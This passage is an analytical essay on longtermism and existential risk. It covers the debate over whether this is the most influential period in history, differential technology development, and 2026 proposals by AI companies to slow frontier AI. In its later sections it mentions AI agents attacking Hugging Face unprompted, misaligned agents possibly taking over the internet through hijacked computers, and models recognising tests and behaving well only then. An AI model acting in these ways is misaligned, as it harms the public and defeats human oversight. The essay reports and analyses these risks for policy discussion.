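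Several of these outcomes are middling. A reformed version of today's world is neither a catastrophe nor a utopia, and a world of enclaves would be terrible for most people without ending civilisation. The group was looking about a century ahead, whereas Bostrom considers periods as long as 100,000 years. Both can be right, because the world could spend a century in one of the group's middling scenarios and still reach an extreme outcome later.

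### Critics of a choice between doom and paradise

Some critics think that dividing the future into ruin and utopia distorts judgement even if both are possible. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), objects to how Bostrom classifies disasters. He classes a genocide that destroys a whole people as "local", because the rest of humanity survives, and so ranks it below an existential risk.

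Bostrom's wording gives critics some support. In *The Future of Humanity*, he calls a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that, morally, perhaps we should regard both this and extinction as unimaginably bad. Classifying catastrophes by scale and permanence doesn't commit anyone to indifference about genocide, but using the classification to set priorities is a problem. Taken literally, his rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome gives no reason to prefer a policy that kills nobody to one that kills a million people, if both leave the same chance of existential catastrophe.

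Bostrom's treatment of climate change shows how a very long view can hide who gets hurt. He cites an estimate that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent fall of 5% to 20% in consumption per person. He calls this a huge harm, but expects economic growth to far outweigh it, since world output grew by about 3,700% in the 20th century. That may be true on average, but it does little to help a farmer whose land floods, especially if the growth happens somewhere else.

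Debates about AI divide researchers in the same way they divide harms. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If Kasirzadeh is right that ordinary harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, this division leaves nobody studying how they combine. Surveillance, for example, harms the people under it now and could also make a later tyranny harder to remove.

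Hope for utopia can distort judgement as much as fear of catastrophe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the belief that AGI is near skews debates about AI's current effects on society, and makes the industry's present course look inevitable and therefore harder to contest. The promise could still be true, even if believing it is convenient for companies. But even if AI could one day cure most diseases, a city would still have to judge a proposed data centre on its own merits, as would a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product.

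## Whether this is the most influential period in history

The idea that the present is unusually decisive is best known as the "hinge of history", a phrase from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He used the phrase in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. He wrote that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. At a talk in Oxford in 2015, he said it was fairly likely that there were no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

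Parfit hardly argued for any of this. MacAskill, who collected these remarks, found that Parfit simply asserts the claim in the books while discussing other subjects. In the talk, Parfit gave one argument, that an asteroid or another disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet. MacAskill tried to make the claim precise enough to test and concluded that it was probably false.

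### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good someone can do with a unit of resources by spending it directly at that time, rather than investing it. He doesn't claim that Parfit had this definition in mind. He chose it because it bears on whether people who want to improve the distant future should spend their money now or save it.

A time can be pivotal without being influential. If a hunter-gatherer once had the chance to shape humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it, that moment was pivotal, but giving the hunter-gatherer more resources would have achieved nothing in particular. An unused opportunity still counts as influence. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they said nothing.

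Knowledge can therefore matter as much as opportunity. In one of MacAskill's examples, you have a 60% chance of making the right decision about how to use some resources, and a person in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right decision is equally valuable in both cases, it is better to pass the resources on, even if up to a quarter of them would be lost on the way.

Influence also varies between people who live at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic can't act on even a very good opportunity to make AI safer. MacAskill therefore tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential in a history that will contain an astronomical number of lives. He suggests taking "among the most influential" to mean in the top million. This is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries.

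### Spending now or investing

If people can expect to influence the future for billions of years, waiting two centuries uses up very little of that time, and their money can grow while they wait. At 5% a year after inflation, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold.

MacAskill takes his framework from Philip Trammell's work on the timing of philanthropy. In Trammell's basic model, the good that people do at any time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines, and how influential the time is. The table shows how many times more influential the present has to be than the later date for spending now to do more good than investing the money at a 5% return and spending it then. The last column assumes that quadrupling the money only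 doubles the good it does.

| Years of waiting | Money multiplied by | Present must be more influential by | The same, if extra money does less good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 50 | 11 | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| 100 | 132 | 132 times | 11 times |
| 200 | 17,000 | 17,000 times | 132 times |

Invested money may never be spent on its intended purpose. A government might seize it, its trustees might change their goals, or humanity might die out. If the chance of losing the money is 1% a year, only 13% of such funds survive for 200 years. The average return is still more than 2,000-fold, so losses on this scale don't defeat the case for waiting.

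The case for investing money now and spending it later depends mostly on how long people will still be able to change the long-run future. If AI or some other technology will settle it within ten years, an investor can expect to multiply the money by only 1.6 before then, and money that arrives afterwards may be worth very little.

### The argument from a low prior

MacAskill first argues that the claim is unlikely before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption he uses, people should start by reasoning as if they were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, a Scot who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million.

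The Earth will probably remain habitable for about a billion years. Even with only a billion people per century, 10^16 people are still to come. If people also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many inhabitants around each, the total would be 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then:

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^-18

This is about as likely as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance rises to one in 100 million.

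Evidence can overcome a low prior. Bayes' rule says how strong it has to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The fraction on the right is called the Bayes factor. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter gives the formula for the odds after the evidence instead, but his figures fit this fraction.) Moving from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial has a Bayes factor of about 3 if it barely reaches the usual standard of significance, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. He doubts that informal arguments about the future can be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

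A claim can be believable despite a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning is a much likelier explanation for it. Events around us seem bigger than distant ones, and people who want more done to prevent extinction have a motive to conclude that the danger is high. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin more than 2,000 years ago, who told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The unification did shape China for two millennia, but few people would now call it the most important moment in history.

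MacAskill (2019) made an earlier version of this argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, using a numerical example to show how such false alarms weaken the evidence. The first Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and the people who fought the world wars all had reason to think they were living at a turning point. If ordinary times produce such evidence even 1% of the time, its Bayes factor can't exceed 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000. He put the probability that this was the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that estimate made-up and very unstable.

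The limit of 100 applies only if the evidence is a general impression of living at a turning point. Today's evidence is more specific, since nobody in the Reformation could point to weapons that might kill most of humanity, or to machines that could do research. If such evidence appeared in only one ordinary century in a million, the Bayes factor could be as high as a million. Nobody knows how often it would appear, so MacAskill's argument is a reason to distrust our impressions, but it doesn't establish how much we should distrust them.

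### Ord's alternative prior

In his reply to MacAskill's post, Ord objected to a prior that treats all centuries alike. He argued that once extinction or lock-in happens, neither can happen later. If the chance of such an event is the same in every century until one occurs, it is more likely to come in any given early century than in any given late one.

For an unknown chance, Ord would start from Laplace's rule of succession, which also gives the odds for Bostrom's urn. If an event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

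1 / (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century would be about one in 2,000. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, a variant that gives more weight to very high and very low rates and lowers the chance to about one in 4,000. But he thinks we should measure time in lives rather than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he counts a century at today's population as about a twentieth of history. That increases the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior, and ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10%.

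MacAskill has several objections. The answer depends on when one starts counting. Counting from the beginning of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, gives one in 20,000. (Measuring time in lives probably removes much of this problem, because early human populations were so small.) The rule also implies that decisive events tend to happen early. Under Laplace's version, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one was only one in 2,001, and Ord accepts that this counts against his prior. Applied to other superlatives, the rule gives absurd answers, such as that the first person ever born had an even chance of being the strongest person who will ever live.

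Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because a strong person today doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's prior seems to imply that extinction or lock-in this century is almost impossible, before we have learned anything about nuclear weapons or AI.

Ord and MacAskill are partly estimating different things. Ord estimates the chance that a decisive event happens in a given century, while MacAskill asks whether people alive now can do more good than people later. A decisive event could happen without anyone being able to affect it. MacAskill agrees that people who live early are more likely to be influential, but he treats this as evidence for updating the prior rather than as part of it. In practice, they differ less than it seems, because MacAskill's own estimate of 0.1% to 1% for this century is far closer to Ord's 2.5%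 than to one in a million trillion.

### What happens if humanity might not survive

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill's version of the claim is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes an astronomical number of future people, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity would survive, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit considers the present the hinge of history partly because humanity might not survive it.

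Mogensen suggests assuming instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for early extinction. Let N be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, in millions. If N were known, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since it isn't known, we have to average over its possible values:

chance = the sum over n of (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

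E(1/N), the average of 1/N, can be far greater than 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average population. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90% chance that 10^24 people will follow. The average population is still close to 10^24, so 1/E(N) is about 10^-18 when N is counted in millions of people. But E(1/N) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times higher.

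The mathematics is right, but almost all of this probability comes from the possibility that everyone dies soon, in which case we would be among the most influential people from now on mainly because so few others would follow. If the future is long, the prior is as low as before. MacAskill had already explained, in a 2020 correction to his post, that he was testing the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future will follow. People who believe in a time of perils think this combination is quite likely if humanity acts wisely. Mogensen's correction makes it easier to believe that people now are at risk of being the last, but it does much less to explain how they could turn out to be the most influential of 10^24 people.

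### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more, and that knowledge will continue to grow. If so, people in the future will probably use any resources we pass on to them better than we can.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European could have done for the distant future in 1600. They believed that witches summoned storms and that mice grew out of straw. They didn't know about supervolcanoes and could have done nothing to stop an asteroid. They also thought slavery was natural and considered women and people of other religions inferior, so their attempts to improve the future might have made it worse. MacAskill thinks they should have passed their money on to us.

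The comparison with 1970 is closer, because people already knew about nuclear weapons and a few had warned about intelligent machines. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new people, only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have made existential risk a priority without that work. He expects our descendants to find equally large gaps in what we know. For example, we have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and little idea of how well civilisation would recover from a disaster.

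This conflicts with another of Parfit's hopes. He believed that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and might make great progress. If he was right, later generations should know much better than we do what to aim for.

Growing knowledge can't justify saving money forever, because each discovery eventually adds less and the remaining future gets shorter. The case for saving also depends on whether later values will be better or only different. MacAskill admits in his 2019 post that if values are just what people happen to care about, the Victorians had a good reason to act on their own values, even clumsily, instead of handing their money to people who would reject those values.

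Mogensen finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. If influence has risen throughout history, people today are already more influential than the roughly 100 billion people who came before them. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being among the million most influential people in a group that size is at most one in 100,000. MacAskill's second argument therefore depends on our being special in much the way his first gives us reason to doubt.

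Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment. Yet he says that people in 1600 may have had a good opportunity to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. He treats this as a possible exception to their low influence, which means it counts as direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources that pays off in the distant future, everything people do for the distant future would be investment, and there would be no choice between spending and investing.

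Mogensen's best objection is that MacAskill compares the wrong things. Someone deciding what to do with money today needs to know whether spending it or investing it will do more good, not whether spending does more good now than it did in 1600. The good done by spending and the good done by investing might have increased together. Mogensen imagines a case in which the two have always been exactly equal, so the upward trend would give no reason to wait.

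If money earns interest and does more good when spent later, investing it beats spending it now unless losses cancel both advantages. Losses that large are possible over centuries, since wars, inflation and unfaithful trustees have ruined many funds. Spending may also stop becoming more effective over time. If humanity goes extinct or a permanent regime takes hold first, later people won't be able to use their greater wisdom.

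### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill accepts that there is some strong evidence for the view that this is the most influential period. In a civilisation that spreads across the stars, nearly everyone would live after it had left its first planet, so people today are unusual in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Because they all live on one planet, a single disaster could reach all of them. The economy is still small, so a given sum is a large share of it. One person can also communicate with almost anyone else at once, whereas a message to the nearest other star system would take more than four years.

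He warns against overstating the importance of this. Living on one planet adds little danger from asteroids, because the yearly chance of a very large impact is about one in 100 million and astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth. Spreading to other planets would also do little to reduce the risk from AI. People may remain on Earth, or at least within the solar system, for tens of thousands of years. Light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour, so settlers there could still influence one another easily. People in many later centuries would therefore share most of these advantages.

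MacAskill thinks the best evidence that this is the most influential period is the speed of growth, which can't last for more than a small part of a long history. If dangerous or powerful technologies decide the future, people are more likely to discover them when they are inventing quickly. Even someone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a period of such fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around now.

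This almost eliminates the astronomical prior, because we already know that we live very early and during fast growth, but it gives much less support to the present century in particular. If we divide that 10% evenly among the 100 centuries in the period, each gets a probability of one in 1,000, the bottom of the range that MacAskill gave in 2019. A higher estimate for this century requires a reason to favour it over the next few.

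Rapid change also has a disadvantage for people who care about the distant future. In a stable world, they can make long-term plans that nobody else has the patience for, but when technology keeps changing, even good plans may soon be useless.

### The next thousand years

Comparisons with the distant past and the very distant future are irrelevant to donors, because they can't send money to the past and hardly any of them expect to save it for a million years. MacAskill therefore considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live in the next thousand years.

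The narrower claim, that this century is the most influential of ten, is far easier to believe. If all ten are equally likely at the outset, this one has a one in ten chance, and evidence with a Bayes factor of only nine would raise that to an even chance. MacAskill still finds the claim unlikely, because the coming centuries may also have fast growth and life on only one planet, and later people will know more.

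MacAskill's argument leaves Parfit's claim largely intact. Parfit said that the next few centuries were decisive, and MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. They disagree more about whether the crucial time is now or somewhat later. That difference is small on the scale of galactic history, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend resources now or save them.

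MacAskill argues that even if the present is enormously influential, donors should try to get their resources to a later time that is more influential still. This works only if the resources will reach that time. He also conceded in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance that this is the most influential century might justify spending a lot on the work that would matter most if it were, because so much would be at stake.

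### Karnofsky's most important century

In the series *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues from a forecast about AI that something other than today's humans, such as digital people or misaligned AI, may become the main force in the world. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) says this could lead to a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and keeps its values for billions of years. If that happens, this century could be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He thinks it is very unclear whether the result would be good or bad, but believes people have a chance to affect it.

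Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, agrees that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems. By this reasoning, someone who finds powerful AI fairly likely on ordinary technical grounds, and thinks it would probably settle the long-run future, doesn't need separate evidence that they live at a special time.

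The second step is weaker, because AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without making this the most important century. If five changes of that size lie between today and a stable galactic civilisation, any of them could matter most. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on lock-in happening soon after advanced AI arrives. By contrast, MacAskill argues that if it is hard to believe that we are among the most influential people ever, we should doubt any story in which AI soon decides everything.

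### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has since moved towards Karnofsky's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that he now takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He contrasted his old way of reasoning, which expects broad trends to continue because special times are rare, with reasoning about how particular technologies work. Having informally compared their predictions, he thought the second had done better on Covid-19, solar power and AI.

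This is weak evidence by itself. MacAskill says he wishes he had made the test more formal, and he may remember the successful predictions better than the failures. He also points out that superforecasters mostly don't share his new views. But they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and his argument from broad trends was much like theirs.

He also gave a reason for singling out the present that was not in his chapter. Companies are increasing their spending on AI so fast that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expects more progress towards human-level AI in the next five to ten years than in any other decade, and said these years "really are a special time". If AI then speeds up research, people will face what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as a rapid succession of decisions that are hard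 to reverse. If many of those decisions come within twenty years, it makes little sense to save for 200 years.

MacAskill did not say this is the most influential time ever, and he doesn't seem to have published a new probability since. But he described an experience that counts against his second argument. When he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, he thought the work was too speculative to have much effect, but he now considers it enormously influential. The people doing that work knew far less about AI than researchers do today, yet acting early seems to have achieved more than waiting for better knowledge would have.

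His old distinction between pivotal and influential times still applies. In the same interview, he noted that companies are trying to build human-level AI without knowing how people should live alongside trillions of artificial beings. "I have no clue what that good society looks like," he said. If nobody else knows either, the coming decade could be the most pivotal in history even though the people living through it have much less influence than they think.

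## Changing the order and pace of technologies

People today can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, or how fast they arrive, whether or not this is the most influential decade in history. Philosophers have recommended changing the order since at least 2002. The pace of AI became a public dispute in 2026, when the heads of the leading companies asked for limits on their own industry and President Trump rejected the idea.

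### Protection before danger

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that people could stop most technologies for good, so he recommended delaying the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote work on vaccines, sensors and protective clothing, and to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible.

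*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, gives a fuller account, addressed mainly to governments and other research funders. It distinguishes protective technologies by how they reduce risk. Some make a dangerous technology safer to use, as software does when it helps DNA manufacturers spot orders for parts of a deadly virus. Others defend against the harm, as vaccines do. A third group provides similar benefits with less danger, as solar power does compared with coal. The paper therefore recommends that funders consider how a new technology will affect the risks from other technologies, and which of those others will exist when the new one arrives.

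Suppose that tools for cheaply designing pathogens will arrive in 10 years, and that good protection (early detection and fast vaccines) will arrive in 20. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is negligible until the tools arrive, 1% from then until the protection arrives, and 0.1% after that.

| Change | Tools arrive | Protection arrives | Chance of 50 years without a catastrophe |
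|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 88% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 91% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 81% |
| Protection eight years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 94% |
| Tools ten years later | Year 20 | Year 20 | 97% |

With these figures, closing the gap between the tools and the protection helps more than doubling the speed of everything.

The protection would have to include several technologies. If an attacker infected 100 people and infections doubled every three days, about 3,200 people would have caught the disease after 15 days and 3.3 million after 45. A network that tests sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could therefore make a large difference by detecting the outbreak on day 15 instead of day 45. Even then, a vaccine developed within 100 days of detection, a target that the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, would come too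 late, because the disease would reach everyone about nine weeks after detection. If masks and air filters lengthened the doubling time to 15 days from the moment of detection, only about 325,000 people would have caught the disease by the time the vaccine was ready.

### What makes the order hard to change

Protective research can create the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2021, the US Agency for International Development began a programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals before they caused a pandemic. Critics warned that identifying the most dangerous viruses would give terrorists a list of what to build, and the agency ended the programme early. Similarly, AI researchers developed a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make AI safer. The method then helped make ChatGPT good enough to start a commercial race.

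Funders also have to recognise a good defence before it exists. Katalin Karikó couldn't get grants for her work on messenger RNA in the 1990s, and her university demoted her. That work later made the first successful Covid-19 vaccines possible.

Competitors are a problem mainly for the part of the policy that delays risky technologies. The last row of the table has the best result, but a single country that kept developing the tools could undo it. Developing protective technologies sooner requires only someone willing to fund them, and Ord thinks this may be possible even where preventing a risky technology is too difficult.

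### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this half of the policy into a programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He worried about catastrophe, but also about the concentrated power that people might create to prevent it, including the kind of surveillance Bostrom described.

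Buterin favours technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, software with mathematically proven security, and systems that let social network users correct misleading posts. He argues that people have tended to govern themselves in places that are easy to defend, such as the Swiss mountains.

The programme is best suited to defending against attacks by small groups, and it could also make a permanent tyranny less likely. It would backfire if the tools helped attackers more than defenders, or if confidence in them led people to accept dangers they couldn't stop. Clean air, for example, would not protect people from a superintelligent AI with hostile aims.

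Buterin acknowledged in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that defence might not be ready in time if advanced AI came soon. He proposed starting with legal liability for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies, and a single authorisation would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off only a rival's chips. This would give a few institutions a great deal of power, even though Buterin's programme is built on decentralisation.

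### Whether advanced AI should come first

Bostrom's 2002 paper made an exception for superintelligence, which he thought was dangerous but desirable to have early. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could help with the dangers of other inventions, such as nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

A drawback of building AI first is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. Suppose that AI built now has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that other inventions have an 8% chance of causing one unless safe AI already exists to prevent it. Building AI first gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving both. If people face the other inventions first and use the time to reduce the risk from AI to 10%, the chance rises to 83%. If they only reduce it to 15%, the chance is 78%, which is worse than building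 AI first.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the total state risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

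The danger from other new technologies is a better reason to develop AI quickly. By Ord's estimates, their total risk this century is about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that faster AI development might reduce the overall risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI, or if their danger is rising.

Damon Binder's rule for when to delay AI, though, uses the other risk in a single year, not these totals. Spread evenly over a century, McAleese's 8% is less than 0.1% a year. On those figures, waiting would be worthwhile for as long as a year of research removed anything close to a percentage point of AI risk, but that percentage point is a guess.

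The ordering argument also assumes that AI arrives all at once, but models that help novices with difficult biology have arrived long before any AI that could protect the world from engineered viruses. Speeding up AI may therefore bring forward the dangers that superintelligence is supposed to remove.

Another problem with waiting is that if people stop developing AI but chips keep improving, many more groups will eventually be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang and suggests slowing progress in hardware too. He prefers delaying all the risky technologies together, because researchers would have longer to make AI safe and people would not have to face the other technologies without its help, but he admits that the necessary cooperation may be hard to achieve.

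### The case for acceleration

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejected delay altogether in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that more technology can solve any material problem and that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He also said there had been a long campaign to demoralise people about technology, under names including "existential risk".

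The manifesto makes a strong argument about the harm people already suffer from disease and poverty. About 60 million people die each year, so if a technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million people would die for each year it was delayed. But this assumes that the technology would be just as safe if it came sooner. If a delay made AI less likely to kill everyone, the lives this saved would have to be weighed against the lives lost by waiting. Acceleration backfires whenever it speeds up the danger but not the protection, which is the case Trammell and Aschenbrenner used as their counterexample.

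In a separate essay that year, Andreessen argued that AI was no more likely to come alive and want to kill people than a toaster is. In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Whether or not the agents wanted anything, the attack makes his argument less reassuring.

### From testing models to slowing them down

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, was still mainly concerned with the release of dangerous models. He compared these models to aircraft and argued that the government should require tests and audits, and should block or reverse the release of any that failed. He had earlier supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

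Testing before release addresses a transition risk, the risk of giving the public a more powerful model. It does little about a model that is dangerous while it is still inside the company. Testing would backfire if regulators tested for the wrong dangers and a pass made everybody less careful.

The next month, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

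He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

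Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment and testing, and learn what happens inside the models.

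If he is right, McAleese's estimate of a percentage point a year was probably too high for 2022 and may be too low now. This somewhat supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause. But the same argument could always justify delaying the pause until the next model, since that model would be more like the dangerous ones than the current model is.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down. But Elon Musk of xAI said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not stop AI from speeding up research inside the companies, which was Amodei's first concern.

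### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation. The table's middle column gives the danger each principle mainly addresses, and the last column gives a way it could go wrong.

| Principle | Danger it mainly addresses | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Harm from a new model before the public has it | Assessors miss an unfamiliar danger and the company proceeds with more confidence |
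| Independent tests, with government power to block a model | Misuse or loss of control after release | The model recognises the test and behaves well only then |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Broken promises and hidden incidents | Evaluators grow too close to the company to criticise it |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones | AI improving itself faster than people can follow | Companies take fewer but larger steps, or unregulated rivals overtake them |
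| Safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further | Capabilities outrunning safeguards generally | Companies aim to pass the threshold instead of being safe |

The fourth principle is the most unusual. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised. He says models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Even if every other stage of development took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, provided each generation needed the previous one's help. A 14-day wait would allow 26.

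At today's slower pace, the limit has less effect. If a new generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens that to 134, and researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. The rule also limits only how often models improve, so it does not protect against a single very large improvement.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the delay let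 the company move staff to security and repair more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. METR, which had begun assessing Anthropic from the inside, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The repairs are a concrete example of what a company would do with more time. They also suggest how much Anthropic had left undone while it was moving faster. The slowdown has been partial. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both continued to release frontier models after September, and that Anthropic released two in November before pausing further general releases.

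### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they could not know whether other companies were applying similar standards. They propose limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models.

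These limits are a response to loss of control, including the gradual kind in which nothing goes visibly wrong. They depend on measuring capability, and OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

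Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, but limits based on it could backfire. Further training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a far more dangerous system. Altman and Brockman say regulators should use perplexity alongside other tests, and the choice of those tests may matter more than the perplexity limit.

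### Critics who want a halt

Many critics think the companies' proposals are too weak. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, argues that if Amodei believes his own warnings, he should stop research on AI that builds its successors. She points out that businesses have barely begun to use existing models, so Anthropic could still make a lot of money without racing to superintelligence. As a precedent, she cites leading biologists' 1974 call for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments.

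That halt worked, but it lasted less than a year and ended when scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. It is therefore as good a precedent for pacing a technology as for stopping one. The biologists also had far less money at stake.

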